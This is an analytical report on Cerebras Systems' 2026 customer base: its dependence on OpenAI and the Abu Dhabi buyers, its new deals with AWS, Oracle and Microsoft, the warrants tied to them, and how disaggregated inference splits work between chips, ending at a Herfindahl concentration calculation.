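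OpenAI was central to how Cerebras presented itself. Under the heading "Selected by the Leaders," the founders' letter describes the OpenAI contract before the AWS partnership. The *Prospectus Summary* lists Cerebras's work for "some of the largest and most demanding customers" as a competitive strength and gives OpenAI and AWS as the examples. The risk summary that follows names both companies, along with G42 and MBZUAI, as customers whose loss or reduced demand would harm the business.

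Fortune wrote that the worries of 2024, including customer concentration and the ties to G42, seemed "for now, far in the rearview mirror," and that the OpenAI partnership seemed key to Cerebras's prospects. But TechInsights' *Cerebras S-1, Episode Two* (2026) judged in April that Cerebras had not addressed customer concentration, even with OpenAI and AWS as customers. The Information called the OpenAI deal "a Double-Edged Sword" in a headline.

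Feldman defended the concentration as normal for a leading company in this market, saying investors understood that companies like Cerebras and Nvidia tend to have a few very large customers (Nolan, 2026, *Cerebras one of the biggest IPOs of the year*). Only a handful of companies do buy computing on this scale, but the comparison with Nvidia understates Cerebras's risk. Nvidia sells to most of the largest AI companies, so it can lose one and still have the others. Cerebras had most of its backlog with one buyer, and its contract with that buyer kept it from selling to some of the others.

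The stronger argument for the contract is that it commits OpenAI for years. G42 cut its purchases by half in 2025, and Cerebras grew only because MBZUAI bought more. OpenAI is contractually obliged to buy a fixed amount and would lose valuable share rights if it left. A sudden halt in orders is therefore less likely than it was with the Abu Dhabi customers.

Feldman also expects OpenAI to be the first of many such buyers. At an event reported by Futurum Group, he asked, "How big is the market for slow search?" and predicted that fast inference would likewise grow from a niche into most of the demand. If he is right, Cerebras could resell capacity that OpenAI gave up, and losing the contract would do less lasting damage. OpenAI's order is good evidence that one major developer will pay for speed, but weaker evidence about the wider market, because OpenAI received a large package of share rights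 as part of the deal.

OpenAI's commitment also depends on Cerebras building on time, since late delivery can give OpenAI the right to leave the contract. This risk is at least as large as the risk that OpenAI will stop buying, which was the main danger with the G42 orders. Cerebras had little experience running data centers at such a scale, and it acknowledged that it had already had disputes with data center providers and delays in opening sites.

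Investors had little evidence on this point when they bought. Nolan wrote on the first day of trading that Cerebras had not yet recognized any revenue from the deal. The first-quarter report, which showed the $16.9 million, came out on June 23, almost six weeks after the company set its offering price.

The offering did make Cerebras less dependent on its customers for cash. Customer deposits kept the company's operations from consuming cash in 2024, and OpenAI's loan supplied half of the $2.0 billion that Cerebras raised in January 2026. With $6.2 billion from public investors, Cerebras could pay for much more of its expansion itself and repay OpenAI if it had to.

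## Amazon and Oracle become customers, March to October 2026

AWS was the first hyperscaler to sign with Cerebras. On March 13, 2026, two months before the share offering, the companies announced that AWS would install CS-3 systems, the computers built around Cerebras's wafer-sized chip, in its data centers. They signed a binding term sheet that month and a full commercial agreement in June. Oracle followed in October, with an announcement that left out most of the commercial terms.

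### From term sheet to lease

Cerebras (2026) wrote that, under the March plan, its systems would run open-source models and Amazon's Nova models. Customers would use these models through Amazon Bedrock, a service that lets developers call AI models without managing the underlying machines. The plan also included a joint system in which Trainium, a chip Amazon designs, would process the user's prompt and Cerebras's chip would generate the answer.

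Under the June agreement, AWS leases Cerebras systems for several years, houses them in its own data centers and has options to buy more. Cerebras also made commitments on price, gave AWS some form of exclusivity and guaranteed it manufacturing capacity.

The size of the first lease is unclear. The June backlog contained nothing from AWS, but this is weak evidence that AWS had committed to very little. Backlog covers contracts under the general revenue rules, while leases fall under a separate standard, so signed lease payments can be missing from it. Feldman forecast that hyperscaler revenue would begin around the middle of 2027, which means the agreement could not reduce Cerebras's customer concentration in 2026.

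The scope of the exclusivity is also unclear. In the March announcement, Amazon (2026) called AWS the first cloud provider for the joint system and described the system as "available exclusively through Amazon Bedrock." This could mean that no other cloud may offer the system, or only that AWS customers have to use it through Bedrock and can't rent the machines directly.

Cerebras's later deals mean AWS can't have an exclusive right to Cerebras's chips in the cloud, or to the general idea of pairing them with another company's processors. Cerebras announced a similar system with AMD in August, agreed to supply Oracle's cloud in October, and announced another joint system with Nvidia on December 1. If the exclusivity covers only the pairing with Trainium, it restricts Cerebras little, since Trainium belongs to Amazon anyway. It might instead cover a wider field for a limited time, which would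 fit Oracle's 2027 start date. Either way, it has done less visible harm to Cerebras's search for customers than the OpenAI exclusivity clause could.

### If AWS stops after the first lease

Cerebras carries most of the risk that AWS never uses its options. The options let AWS wait to see whether its customers will pay for fast answers, while Cerebras has to be ready to supply the machines. If AWS never ordered more, it would still owe the rent on the first systems and would have spent money on space, power and engineering, but it would owe nothing for the systems it chose not to order.

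The capacity guarantee makes this more expensive for Cerebras. In its August results, Cerebras said it had added production lines at three contract manufacturers and would increase its manufacturing capacity more than tenfold during 2026. If AWS left its share unused, Cerebras could use it to build machines for OpenAI, so the guarantee would cost Cerebras the most if both customers slowed their buying at the same time.

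If AWS ordered heavily while Cerebras was short of machines, Cerebras might have to choose between honoring its guarantee to AWS and meeting its delivery dates for OpenAI.

Cerebras also still owns the machines it leases. When the term ends, AWS can presumably return them, and Cerebras then has to find another user for equipment that may be out of date. Nvidia's announcement of the December partnership listed two successors to the CS-3, the CS-4 and CS-5, on the companies' roadmap for 2027. A CS-3 that AWS starts using early that year could therefore be two generations old before a multi-year lease ends.

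The price commitments also protect AWS, because Cerebras may be unable to charge AWS more if Cerebras's costs rise or other buyers become willing to pay more.

In return, Cerebras doesn't have to lease data centers to serve AWS, as it does for OpenAI, because AWS provides its own space and power. Losing AWS would leave Cerebras with idle machines and factory capacity but no empty data centers, so it would be less dangerous than losing the same amount of computing demand from OpenAI.

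### The warrant

In June 2026, Cerebras gave AWS a warrant to buy up to 2,696,678 nonvoting shares at $100 each. A tenth of them, 269,668 shares, vested immediately, according to the quarterly report Cerebras filed that month. The other 2,427,010 vest in batches as Amazon's total payments to Cerebras pass set thresholds. Amazon has five years from the issue date to reach those thresholds, and the warrant expires on June 19, 2033.

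Cerebras has not disclosed the thresholds in dollars, so the reward per dollar spent is unknown. If the first AWS revenue arrives in mid-2027, about one year of the five-year limit will have passed before Amazon pays much, unless it pays in advance.

Cerebras gave G42 and OpenAI warrants to buy shares for a cent or less each, so those warrants are worth almost the full market price of the stock. AWS's exercise price is $100 a share, so it gains only the amount by which the market price exceeds $100. AWS would have to pay Cerebras about $270 million to buy all its shares, while OpenAI would pay about $334 in total for more than twelve times as many.

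The $100 price probably dates from the March negotiations. Private investors had paid $89.02 a share in January, so a $100 price would have given AWS a reason to help Cerebras grow but no immediate profit. By the time Cerebras issued the warrant, its shares had begun trading publicly at far higher prices, so the warrant was already valuable.

That value was gone by November 12, when the shares closed at $97.75 and AWS would have lost $2.25 on each share it bought through the warrant. The shares jumped after the close that day, when Cerebras published its third-quarter results and announced the Microsoft deal. *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock* (Wheatley, 2026) put the gain at 17% in its headline. By November 30 the shares had slipped back to just under $100. The next morning they reached $126.11 on news of the partnership with Nvidia, according to Inquisitr's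 *Cerebras shares jump more than 19% on multiyear AI inference deal* (2026).

| Share price | Gain on AWS's vested shares | Gain on AWS's full warrant | Gain on OpenAI's full warrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| $201.01 (June 5) | $27 million | $272 million | $6.72 billion |
| $97.75 (November 12) | none | none | $3.27 billion |
| $126.11 (morning of December 1) | $7 million | $70 million | $4.22 billion |

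These are the gains from buying the shares and selling them immediately. The figures for the full warrants assume that every share had vested. AWS has until 2033 to exercise its warrant, so the warrant was still worth something in November, when the share price was slightly below $100. But if orders disappoint and the stock falls, the unvested shares give Amazon little reason to buy more machines at the time when the incentive would help Cerebras most.

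Even at June's share price, the whole warrant covers only about 1.2% of the company. A company of Amazon's size is unlikely to choose its data center equipment for a gain of $272 million spread over five years. The money AWS can make by selling fast answers should matter much more.

The warrant may have a larger effect on Cerebras's accounts. As with OpenAI's warrant, the deduction from revenue depends on the value at grant, so a later fall in the share price doesn't reduce it. Cerebras's balance of customer warrants rose from $516 million at the end of March to $1.13 billion at the end of June. G42's second warrant added $149 million, and the quarter's deductions removed $44 million. The remaining increase of about $507 million must come from AWS, from further OpenAI shares or from both. AWS could plausibly account for at least half, given that the immediate gain on its warrant was $272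 million at the June 5 share price. Cerebras may therefore report lower GAAP revenue from AWS for years, even if AWS never exercises the warrant.

### How disaggregated inference works

Disaggregated inference means splitting the work of answering a prompt between two kinds of machines. At AWS it will work like this:

1. The Trainium chips read the prompt. They process its tokens in parallel and compute a set of intermediate results for each one, called keys and values, which the model will consult whenever it writes a later token. This stage is called prefill.
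2. AWS's high-speed network, the Elastic Fabric Adapter, carries these stored results (the KV cache) to a Cerebras CS-3.
3. The CS-3 writes the answer. For each new token it reads the model's weights and the cache, picks the token, adds that token's keys and values to the cache, and starts again. This stage is called decode, and it continues until the answer is complete.

The two stages strain different parts of a chip. Suppose a model has 100 billion weights, each stored in one byte, and uses all of them for every token. During prefill, a chip can load each weight once and apply it to thousands of prompt tokens, so its speed depends mostly on how much arithmetic it can do. During decode, it has to read all 100 gigabytes again for every token it writes, so giving one user 1,000 tokens per second would require reading 100 terabytes of memory per second. When a chip serves many users together,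 it can use each reading for all of them, but its memory must still be very fast to give each user answers at that speed.

Cerebras's on-chip memory is fast enough for decode, but small. SiliconANGLE's *AWS will bring Cerebras' wafer-size WSE-3 chip to its cloud platform* (2026) lists 900,000 cores and 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory for the current version. The model in the example would fill at least three wafers, even before storing any user's cache. With so little memory, using a wafer for prefill is wasteful, because a chip with slower memory can do that work well.

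The split also has drawbacks. The cache for a long prompt is large, and the user has to wait while it crosses the network. The operator has to buy the two kinds of machines in the right proportion. If customers send long documents and want short replies, the Trainium chips will be overloaded while the wafers sit idle. Short questions that need long answers will cause the opposite problem. The design that Cerebras announced with Nvidia partly addresses this by letting operators move Nvidia's processors between prompt processing and other work as demand changes.

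### The fivefold claim

Cerebras claims that the pairing with Trainium will provide "5x more high-speed token capacity in the same hardware footprint." SiliconANGLE reported this as a fivefold increase in how fast models generate output, but capacity is the number of fast tokens the equipment can produce for all its users together. Under Cerebras's wording, the same equipment can serve about five times as many users, with each getting answers about as fast as before.

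The fivefold claim appears to compare the joint system with Cerebras's own systems doing both stages of the work, not with Nvidia's processors or Trainium alone. In August, Cerebras said the AMD version keeps "Cerebras speed" while raising throughput by up to five times, and promised the "same 5x throughput benefits" on Bedrock.

If a CS-3 spends 80% of its time reading prompts and 20% writing answers, moving the prompt reading elsewhere lets it write five times as much. If it spends half its time on each, output only doubles. A fivefold gain is therefore most plausible for work with very long prompts, such as coding, where an agent rereads files and earlier steps before each action. Ordinary chat would probably gain less.

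That calculation leaves out the space the Trainium chips occupy. If the "footprint" includes them and they take up half of it, each wafer has to produce ten times as much output as before for a fivefold overall gain. Amazon Web Services said in March that giving the CS-3 only decode work would allow "dramatically higher capacity." That explains where the gain comes from but not how the companies count the hardware. The figure is best treated as a forecast for favorable workloads until customers can test the service on Bedrock.

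The effect on Cerebras's sales could be positive or negative. If one wafer does the work of five, AWS needs a fifth as many wafers to meet the same demand, so Cerebras sells more machines only if lower costs attract enough new use. AWS will also keep offering cheaper Trainium-only options alongside the joint system, AWS vice president Nafea Bshara said, according to IEEE ComSoc's *AWS to deploy AI inference chips from Cerebras in its data centers*. Cerebras therefore earns money only from the part of AWS's inference business where customers will pay extra for speed, and it shares that part with Trainium.

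Amazon said in March that the service would launch "in the next couple of months." By August, Cerebras expected disaggregated inference to reach Bedrock in the first quarter of 2027. Amazon may have been referring to a simpler service running on Cerebras's systems alone, but Feldman's forecast for hyperscaler revenue suggests that neither version would bring in much before mid-2027.

During that delay, AWS lost some of its lead. Cerebras expected to have the AMD version in production in the fourth quarter of 2026. The Nvidia version, which uses Nvidia's GB300 systems for prefill and the CS-3 for decode, was due in Cerebras's own cloud by the end of the year, and installation in customers' data centers had already begun. Customers may be able to buy disaggregated inference directly from Cerebras before it reaches Bedrock, which makes AWS's service less distinctive and Cerebras less dependent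 on AWS to prove that disaggregated inference works.

### Oracle's announcement

On October 27, 2026, Oracle and Cerebras announced that Oracle Cloud Infrastructure, Oracle's cloud business, would offer inference on Cerebras's systems. The companies said the service is "planned to be available in calendar year 2027" (Sugue, 2026, *Cerebras to bring fast AI inference to Oracle cloud*). It is meant for AI labs, businesses and developers whose agents work through many steps, where each slow answer delays the next step.

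On an earnings call in March, Clay Magouyrk, one of Oracle's two chief executives, had named Cerebras and another chip company, Positron, among the "emerging designs" that Oracle offers alongside Nvidia and AMD processors, according to GMT8 Press. The October announcement gave customers a date, but it was still at least two months and possibly more than a year away.

*Oracle will offer Cerebras AI computers in its cloud from 2027* (Dina, 2026) reports that the machines will run in Oracle's own data centers, which makes the deal more than a marketplace listing. Oracle did not say how much hardware it would use. Mahesh Thiagarajan, the president of Oracle Cloud Infrastructure, said that Cerebras would "add another ultrafast and deterministic option to our broad compute portfolio," and Feldman spoke about what developers could build. Both described what Oracle's customers will be able to use,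 without explaining what Oracle will pay for.

Whether Oracle buys the systems, leases them or only resells computing on them makes a large difference to Cerebras:

- If Oracle buys them, Cerebras can book the revenue at delivery, and Oracle bears the loss if its customers don't use them.
- If Oracle leases them, Cerebras receives rent over several years and still owns the machines at the end, as with AWS.
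- If Oracle shares revenue with Cerebras as customers use the service, Cerebras could install expensive machines and earn very little from them.

It is also unclear whether Oracle promised to spend a minimum amount, how long the agreement lasts, and whether Oracle received share rights as G42, OpenAI and AWS did. The announcement therefore shows that Oracle plans to offer the service, but not that it has committed to buy anything.

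Oracle could become a large customer. It plans to spend $70 billion on capital projects in the year to May 2027, according to Dina. One percent of that would be $700 million, more than Cerebras's revenue in 2025. Investors seem to have seen some of this potential, since Cerebras's shares rose about 9.5% on the day.

But Cerebras will have to compete for that money inside Oracle's own cloud. On the same day, Oracle (2026) announced that it would also offer TPUs, the AI chips Google designs for its own data centers. Oracle announced deals with Nvidia and Intel at the same conference. The closest rival may be SambaNova, another maker of inference chips. According to SambaNova (2026), Oracle plans to deploy SambaNova's SN50 systems for AI labs that need fast, efficient token generation, which is also the main selling point of Cerebras's machines. Oracle can start with small quantities from several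 such suppliers and expand only the ones its customers choose.

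## The Microsoft deal and how the three hyperscalers compare

Cerebras disclosed its third hyperscaler customer on November 12, 2026, along with its third-quarter results. The earnings release didn't name the customer, but Feldman confirmed on the earnings call that it was Microsoft, according to International Business Times' *Cerebras Stock Surges After Microsoft Deal* (2026). 证券时报 summarized the release as saying that Cerebras had agreed a major cloud deal with one of the world's three largest cloud providers and would give details in 2027.

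### What Cerebras disclosed about Microsoft

Feldman told CNBC that the companies signed the deal in October and that he expected it to start bringing in revenue in the first quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Cerebras Core Revenue Beats Forecasts as Microsoft Deal Could Add 2027 Sales* (2026). Cerebras has not disclosed how much Microsoft will buy, how long the agreement lasts, where the machines will run, what Microsoft will use them for, or whether either company agreed to any exclusivity.

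These details all come from Cerebras's chief executive, Feldman. EconoTimes and ServerNews both rely on his account, and neither quotes anyone at Microsoft. By contrast, Amazon published its own description of its partnership in March, and an Oracle executive commented on Oracle's in October. Microsoft's apparent silence leaves it unclear how important the deal is to Microsoft, but it is no reason to doubt that the contract exists, since the chief executive of a listed company would take a serious legal risk by inventing one.

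Cerebras's shares rose 17.7% to $115.06 in premarket trading on November 13. The company had also raised its revenue forecast, so the rise was not due to the Microsoft deal alone.

The revenue date is surprisingly early, since in August Feldman had expected the first hyperscaler revenue around the middle of 2027. Microsoft could now be the first of the three to pay, even though it signed last.

One possible explanation is that Microsoft is buying machines outright, which would let Cerebras book the revenue at delivery. Microsoft might instead be renting capacity in Cerebras's own cloud, which would fit the release's description of a cloud deal. But Cerebras had little capacity to spare. ServerNews reported that the company expected cloud revenue to stay roughly flat in the fourth quarter because it lacked data center space. Cerebras had secured most of the 700 megawatts of data center capacity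 it planned, but the expansion would start in December at the earliest, and it expected to have that capacity in service by mid-2027. A hardware purchase therefore seems somewhat more likely. Either way, a small trial would be enough to produce some revenue by March 2027.

Cerebras's reliance on OpenAI depends partly on which models Microsoft runs on the machines. Microsoft is one of OpenAI's largest shareholders and sells OpenAI's models through Azure, its cloud business. If Microsoft uses Cerebras's machines to serve those models, both companies' orders will depend partly on how popular the models remain. Microsoft's demand would be more independent of OpenAI's if it used the machines to serve its own models or those of other developers.

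Microsoft also competes with OpenAI to some degree because it has its own models. OpenAI's contract limits what Cerebras can sell to certain named competitors, so either Microsoft is not on that list or this deal falls outside the restriction.

### How the deal differs from the marketplace listing

Cerebras was already selling its services through Microsoft Marketplace in June 2026, which didn't require Microsoft to buy any computing itself. The October agreement must go further in some way, because Feldman presented Microsoft as a new customer, and listing Cerebras's services wouldn't make it one. He also said revenue would begin in 2027, which would be an odd way to describe a sales channel that was already open.

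The two arrangements would also affect customer concentration differently. A hundred businesses buying from Cerebras through a marketplace would normally count as a hundred customers, but if Microsoft leased the machines and sold computing to those same businesses, Cerebras would have only one customer, Microsoft. Successful hyperscaler deals could therefore leave Cerebras with a few very large customers even as many more people used its chips.

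### The three deals side by side

| | AWS | Oracle | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Announced March 13, 2026; full agreement in June | Announced October 27, 2026 | Signed in October 2026; announced November 12 |
| Form of the deal | Multi-year lease of Cerebras systems, with options for more | Inference service on Oracle's cloud; payment terms undisclosed | Described as a cloud deal; terms undisclosed |
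| Whose data centers | Amazon's | Oracle's | Undisclosed |
| Start of revenue | Around mid-2027, by Feldman's August forecast | Service due in 2027; no revenue date given | First quarter of 2027, by Feldman's November forecast |
| Equity component | Warrant for about 2.7 million shares at $100 each | None disclosed | None disclosed |
| Disclosed value | None | None | None |

Of the three companies, only AWS is known to have committed to taking machines, and the quantity is undisclosed. Oracle's agreement is a plan to offer a service. Microsoft's may be larger than either, but there is less public evidence for it than for the other two.

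The empty equity entries could still change. Cerebras gave share rights to G42, OpenAI and AWS, so a warrant for Microsoft or Oracle would fit its usual practice. AWS received its warrant about three months after the first announcement, when the companies signed the full agreement. If Microsoft and Oracle receive no share rights, that would be a good sign for Cerebras, because it would mean large buyers no longer need a stake in the company to choose its chips.

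Going by Feldman's forecasts, none of the three hyperscalers had brought in revenue by November. Cerebras's backlog has hardly grown, so some observers also suspect that the deals are small, but the September backlog excluded Oracle and Microsoft.

### Whether there are really three

Cerebras has three hyperscaler customers if Oracle counts as one. If the term covered only the three largest cloud providers, the group in which the earnings release places Microsoft, Cerebras would have two.

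A broader definition would add Meta. Sacra's *Cerebras Systems* cites Meta as its first example of "major hyperscaler distribution partnerships". Meta chose Cerebras to power its Llama API, which gives developers access to Meta's Llama models. Sacra reports that developers get answers from Llama 4 up to 18 times faster on Cerebras than on GPU-based alternatives.

Meta has data centers on a hyperscaler's scale, but it built them mainly to run its own products. However, it also offers Cerebras's computing to outside developers through the Llama API, much as AWS plans to do, so it is reasonable to count Meta as a fourth distribution partner. Sacra's second example, OpenAI's Codex-Spark, is harder to justify because OpenAI runs that model for its own subscribers.

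Meta is a useful precedent because it announced its partnership with Cerebras in April 2025, long enough ago to have produced sales. Only G42 and MBZUAI reached 10% of Cerebras's revenue that year, so Meta brought in less than $51 million. By the same reasoning, Meta contributed less than $19.3 million in the first quarter of 2026. Despite Meta's fame and Cerebras's large speed advantage, the partnership did not become a major source of revenue in its first year.

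AWS could still do much better than Meta. Meta's Llama API offers one family of models, and its success depends on how many developers want them. Amazon Bedrock offers models from many companies to businesses that already run much of their software on AWS. But Meta's record is a reason to wait for orders before treating any new partner as a large customer.

### Access to users and data centers

The best argument for selling through hyperscalers is that they have the customers. A company that uses Azure or AWS already has an account, a billing arrangement and usually a security review, so it can try a new chip without negotiating with a new supplier. Otherwise, Cerebras has to win such companies one at a time. In August it announced cloud capacity agreements with two makers of AI coding tools, Cognition and Lovable, and listed Block, Figma, AlphaSense and GSK among its customers, according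 to its second-quarter release, reprinted by StorageNewsletter (2026).

Oracle's plan shows how Cerebras could reach a hyperscaler's customers. The partnership builds on inference services that Oracle already sells, including its Dedicated AI Clusters, according to ServerNews' *В Oracle Cloud Infrastructure появятся ускорители Cerebras* (2026). These clusters reserve computing for a single customer. If Oracle offers Cerebras's machines this way, a business could reserve fast inference through its existing Oracle contract.

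Some of these sales would replace direct ones. If Lovable moved from Cerebras's cloud to AWS, Cerebras would lose a cloud customer and receive only part of what Lovable paid Amazon. This matters less while Cerebras is short of data center space, because it can't serve every direct customer anyway. It could mean a significant loss of revenue once Cerebras has empty capacity to fill.

Hyperscalers also have the buildings and electricity that Cerebras urgently needs. In the third quarter, its core revenue was about $145 million from cloud services and $86 million from hardware. It forecast $310 million to $330 million in total for the fourth quarter, with cloud revenue roughly unchanged. Hardware would have to bring in about $165 million to $185 million, around twice its third-quarter revenue. Until Cerebras opens more data centers, it can grow quickly only by selling to customers who have somewhere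 to put the machines.

Hyperscalers are also creditworthy. Cerebras needed advance payments from G42 and a loan from OpenAI to build what those customers ordered. It would still have to finance the machines it leases to Amazon, but it should be able to borrow fairly easily against a multi-year lease to a company with Amazon's credit.

### Bargaining power

Hyperscalers' size also gives them a strong position in negotiations. AWS obtained price commitments, guaranteed manufacturing capacity and a warrant, and kept the option to order more. Cerebras wanted a well-known cloud partner before its share offering, while Amazon had many other ways to serve its customers.

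On the day Oracle announced the Cerebras service, it also agreed to expand to "multi-gigawatt scale" with Nvidia's newest servers, called Vera Rubin, as Nellis reported in *Oracle expands chip supply deal with Nvidia, adds Google and Cerebras offerings* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said these systems can bring in up to $40 billion in revenue per gigawatt. One gigawatt could therefore be worth up to about 42 times the core revenue that Cerebras expects from all its customers in 2026. If Oracle dropped Cerebras, Cerebras would lose one of its three hyperscaler customers, with little effect on Oracle's own business.

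Microsoft has alternatives too. In July it turned to AMD for large clusters of processors (Morgan, *Microsoft Taps AMD For At Scale AI CPU And GPU Clusters*, 2026). A cloud company with several suppliers can ask each for a better price, and it may keep a small supplier partly for that purpose.

GPU shortages are helping Cerebras for now. Wheatley reported that Feldman told analysts long lead times and higher costs for GPUs had created an opening, particularly for hardware sales. Feldman is probably right, but hyperscalers that buy Cerebras's machines because GPUs are late may stop when the GPUs arrive. They are likely to keep buying if their customers want the speed.

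### Hyperscalers as rival chip designers

Amazon and Microsoft also design their own AI chips. Amazon released Trainium3 in December 2025, and Microsoft introduced Maia 200, a chip for inference, the next month. When a hyperscaler moves a job to its own chips, it doesn't have to pay Nvidia, AMD or Cerebras to do it.

Trainium3 and Maia 200 don't yet match Cerebras's main strength, which is how fast it generates text for a single user. Both keep models mostly in high-bandwidth memory, as GPUs do. Trainium3 can read about 4.9 terabytes per second from that memory, and Maia 200 about 7. If a chip must read all of a 100-gigabyte model for every token, a single Trainium3 can generate at most 49 tokens per second for one user, and a single Maia 200 at most 70. Operators can go faster by dividing the model among many chips, but reaching 1,000 tokens per second would take about fifteen Maia 200 chips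 even with no delay between them, and in practice the chips lose time exchanging results.

Hyperscalers' in-house chips can even help Cerebras sell its own. AWS plans to use Trainium to process prompts and Cerebras's chip to generate answers, so each Trainium chip that Amazon installs could be paired with a Cerebras wafer. Microsoft could do something similar with the processors it already has, because Cerebras has announced joint systems with both AMD and Nvidia. Nvidia announced on December 1 that the Nvidia version uses Dynamo, its software for running inference. Neither Microsoft nor Cerebras has said whether their deal includes such a pairing.

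In the longer term, the danger for Cerebras is that Amazon and Microsoft will learn from selling fast inference which customers pay extra for speed, how much they pay and what they use it for. They can leave the business to Cerebras if it stays small, but if it becomes large, they will have a reason to design a chip for it and the sales data to justify the investment. If they built one, Cerebras would be competing with the companies that control access to its customers.

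Oracle is less of a threat in this respect because it gets its AI chips from other companies, though Cerebras could still lose Oracle's orders to one of them, such as SambaNova.

### How easily a hyperscaler could stop

A cloud company can also withdraw a service much more easily than OpenAI can leave its contract. AWS is bound only by its first lease, and Oracle and Microsoft may not have committed to any minimum.

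The hyperscalers' customers can also leave Cerebras easily. A developer who uses a model through a cloud service generally doesn't see which chip runs it. If the same model becomes available on cheaper hardware at an acceptable speed, the developer may be able to switch by changing a setting. These customers aren't tied to Cerebras's hardware the way OpenAI's future models are through joint design.

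Reliability could decide whether a trial grows into something larger. According to ServerNews, the investment firm Culper Research alleges that Cerebras's wafers fail after about two years of use. Culper profits if Cerebras's shares fall, so its claim should be treated with caution, but it would matter greatly if true. Hyperscalers are well placed to test it because they track equipment failures across very large fleets. Their decision to sign is mildly reassuring, but a repeat order after a year or two of heavy use would be much stronger evidence that the wafers last.

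Demand from the three hyperscalers may also depend partly on OpenAI, which signed a large computing contract with each of them in 2025. If OpenAI cut its spending sharply, it could need less from Cerebras, and Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle could be left with spare capacity and less reason to buy new machines. The new customers therefore protect Cerebras better if OpenAI changes suppliers than if OpenAI's own business shrinks.

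## Who paid Cerebras in late 2026

The hyperscaler deals came too late to affect Cerebras's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which ended on September 30. MBZUAI was still the largest customer, with 38% of revenue, followed by OpenAI with 34% and G42 with 7%. Together, the three accounted for 79%. A year earlier, MBZUAI had accounted for 70% and G42 for 14%, and OpenAI had not yet signed its contract.

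### Customer shares in dollars

When total revenue is growing, a customer's share of it can fall even if its purchases hold steady, so converting the percentages to dollars helps. YCharts' *Cerebras Systems, Inc. (CBRS)* lists revenue of $135.7 million for the third quarter of 2025 and $210.8 million for the third quarter of 2026, an increase of 55%.

| GAAP revenue | Q3 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
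|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBZUAI | 70% ($95 million) | 63% ($122 million) | part of the other 68% | 38% ($80 million) |
| G42 | 14% ($19 million) | 11% ($21 million) | part of the other 68% | 7% ($15 million) |
| OpenAI | no contract yet | 9% ($17 million) | 32% ($58 million) | 34% ($72 million) |
| All other buyers | 16% ($22 million) | 17% ($33 million) | part of the other 68% | 21% ($44 million) |
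| Total | $135.7 million | $193.4 million | $180.1 million | $210.8 million |

Most of the shares are rounded to whole percentages, so each dollar figure could be off by about $1 million. The $44 million for other buyers could be off by about $3 million because it is the remainder after subtracting three rounded shares.

OpenAI's $72 million made up about 95% of the year's $75 million increase in revenue. Without OpenAI, revenue would have grown only about 2.5%, from $135.7 million to $139 million. Sales to the smaller buyers doubled, but the two Abu Dhabi customers spent $19 million less, which offset most of that gain.

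Cerebras's revenue from OpenAI more than tripled between the first and second quarters of 2026. On the August earnings call, Bob Komin, Cerebras's chief financial officer, attributed most of the growth in core revenue to cloud services, including faster deployment for OpenAI, according to the transcript in Zhitong Finance. He also said that some hardware customers were struggling to get new data centers ready. Newsquawk's *Cerebras (CBRS) Q2 2026 (USD)* reports hardware revenue of $54.1 million, below the $73.1 million analysts had expected, and cloud revenue above expectations. OpenAI's share of revenue therefore rose partly because other customers' data centers weren't ready for their hardware.

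Revenue also overstates how much OpenAI pays for computing. In the third quarter, $16.4 million of Cerebras's revenue was pass-through billing for data center costs. If Cerebras billed all of it to OpenAI, it made up 23% of the $72 million in revenue from OpenAI.

### Whether Abu Dhabi really bought less

The decline in Abu Dhabi's purchases may be mostly an accounting effect. Hardware revenue in the third quarter was $68.9 million under GAAP but about $86 million on Cerebras's core measure. Warrant deductions account for the difference of about $17 million. G42 is the most likely source of these deductions, since OpenAI's should fall mainly on cloud revenue and AWS had not yet brought in any revenue.

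If all of the $17 million relates to sales to G42 and MBZUAI, the two bought about $112 million of computing before the deduction, compared with $114 million a year earlier. That would be about 49% of core revenue, more than their 45% of GAAP revenue. OpenAI's share would be about 32% if it accounts for all the deductions from cloud revenue. On this reading, Cerebras has added a large customer while its old ones kept buying at about the same rate. That is healthier than losing them, but it leaves Cerebras more dependent on Abu Dhabi than it appears from the GAAP shares.

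Cerebras earned $95 million in GAAP revenue from the pair, $26 million more than its entire hardware revenue, so they must have bought at least $26 million in cloud and other services. Some of their business may therefore be steadier than hardware orders.

The fourth quarter could reverse part of the shift away from Abu Dhabi. Cerebras's forecast implies that hardware revenue will roughly double, adding about $90 million to core revenue. If G42 and MBZUAI bought all the additional machines, their share of core revenue would rise to about 63%. If new customers bought them and the pair's purchases stayed flat, that share would fall to about 35%. The lower figure is possible because Komin said in August that Cerebras was in late-stage talks with new customers on several hardware deals, potentially worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Heavy deliveries to Abu Dhabi in a single quarter could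 still make MBZUAI dominant again.

### The smaller buyers

Sales to customers other than the big three rose from $22 million to $44 million in a year. None of these customers reached 10% of revenue, so each spent less than about $21 million in the quarter. They presumably include many of the companies that Cerebras named in August, such as the coding company Cognition, the design software company Figma and the security company CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike uses language models on Cerebras's machines to inspect business network traffic as it passes, which works only if the models answer quickly enough not to delay the traffic.

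In the first quarter, nearly all the smaller buyers seem to have been American. Cerebras's quarterly report attributes $123.2 million of revenue to customers billed in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and MBZUAI's purchases came to about $122 million. If Cerebras billed the university in Abu Dhabi, all its other customers in those three regions spent no more than about $2 million in total. The agreement with Lovable, which Feldman presented in August as part of Cerebras's progress in Europe, therefore gave it a customer in a region where it had sold very little outside Abu Dhabi.

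The $44 million probably included little or no hyperscaler revenue, and none can be identified in it. In August, Feldman forecast that the first such revenue would come in mid-2027. He may have meant only hyperscalers other than AWS, but AWS's own service was not due to open before the first quarter of 2027. The $44 million may include sales through AWS's or Microsoft's marketplace, but those sales don't make AWS or Microsoft a customer. It could also include revenue from Meta, which would be hyperscaler revenue if Meta counts as a hyperscaler.

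The doubling is still encouraging because Cerebras achieved it without the hyperscalers. But $44 million a quarter is about $176 million a year, which is less than OpenAI and Abu Dhabi together would spend in five months at their third-quarter 2026 rate.

### The Herfindahl index

The Herfindahl index is the sum of the squares of each percentage share. Competition authorities use it to measure how far a few sellers dominate a market, but it works equally well for a company's customers. A company with one customer scores 10,000, one with two equal customers scores 5,000, and one with a hundred equal customers scores 100. Squaring gives large customers much more weight than small ones.

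If G42 and MBZUAI count as one buyer, their combined share in the third quarter of 2025 was 84%, and the index was 84² = 7,056. A year later, their share was 45% and OpenAI's was 34%, so the index was 45² + 34² = 3,181.

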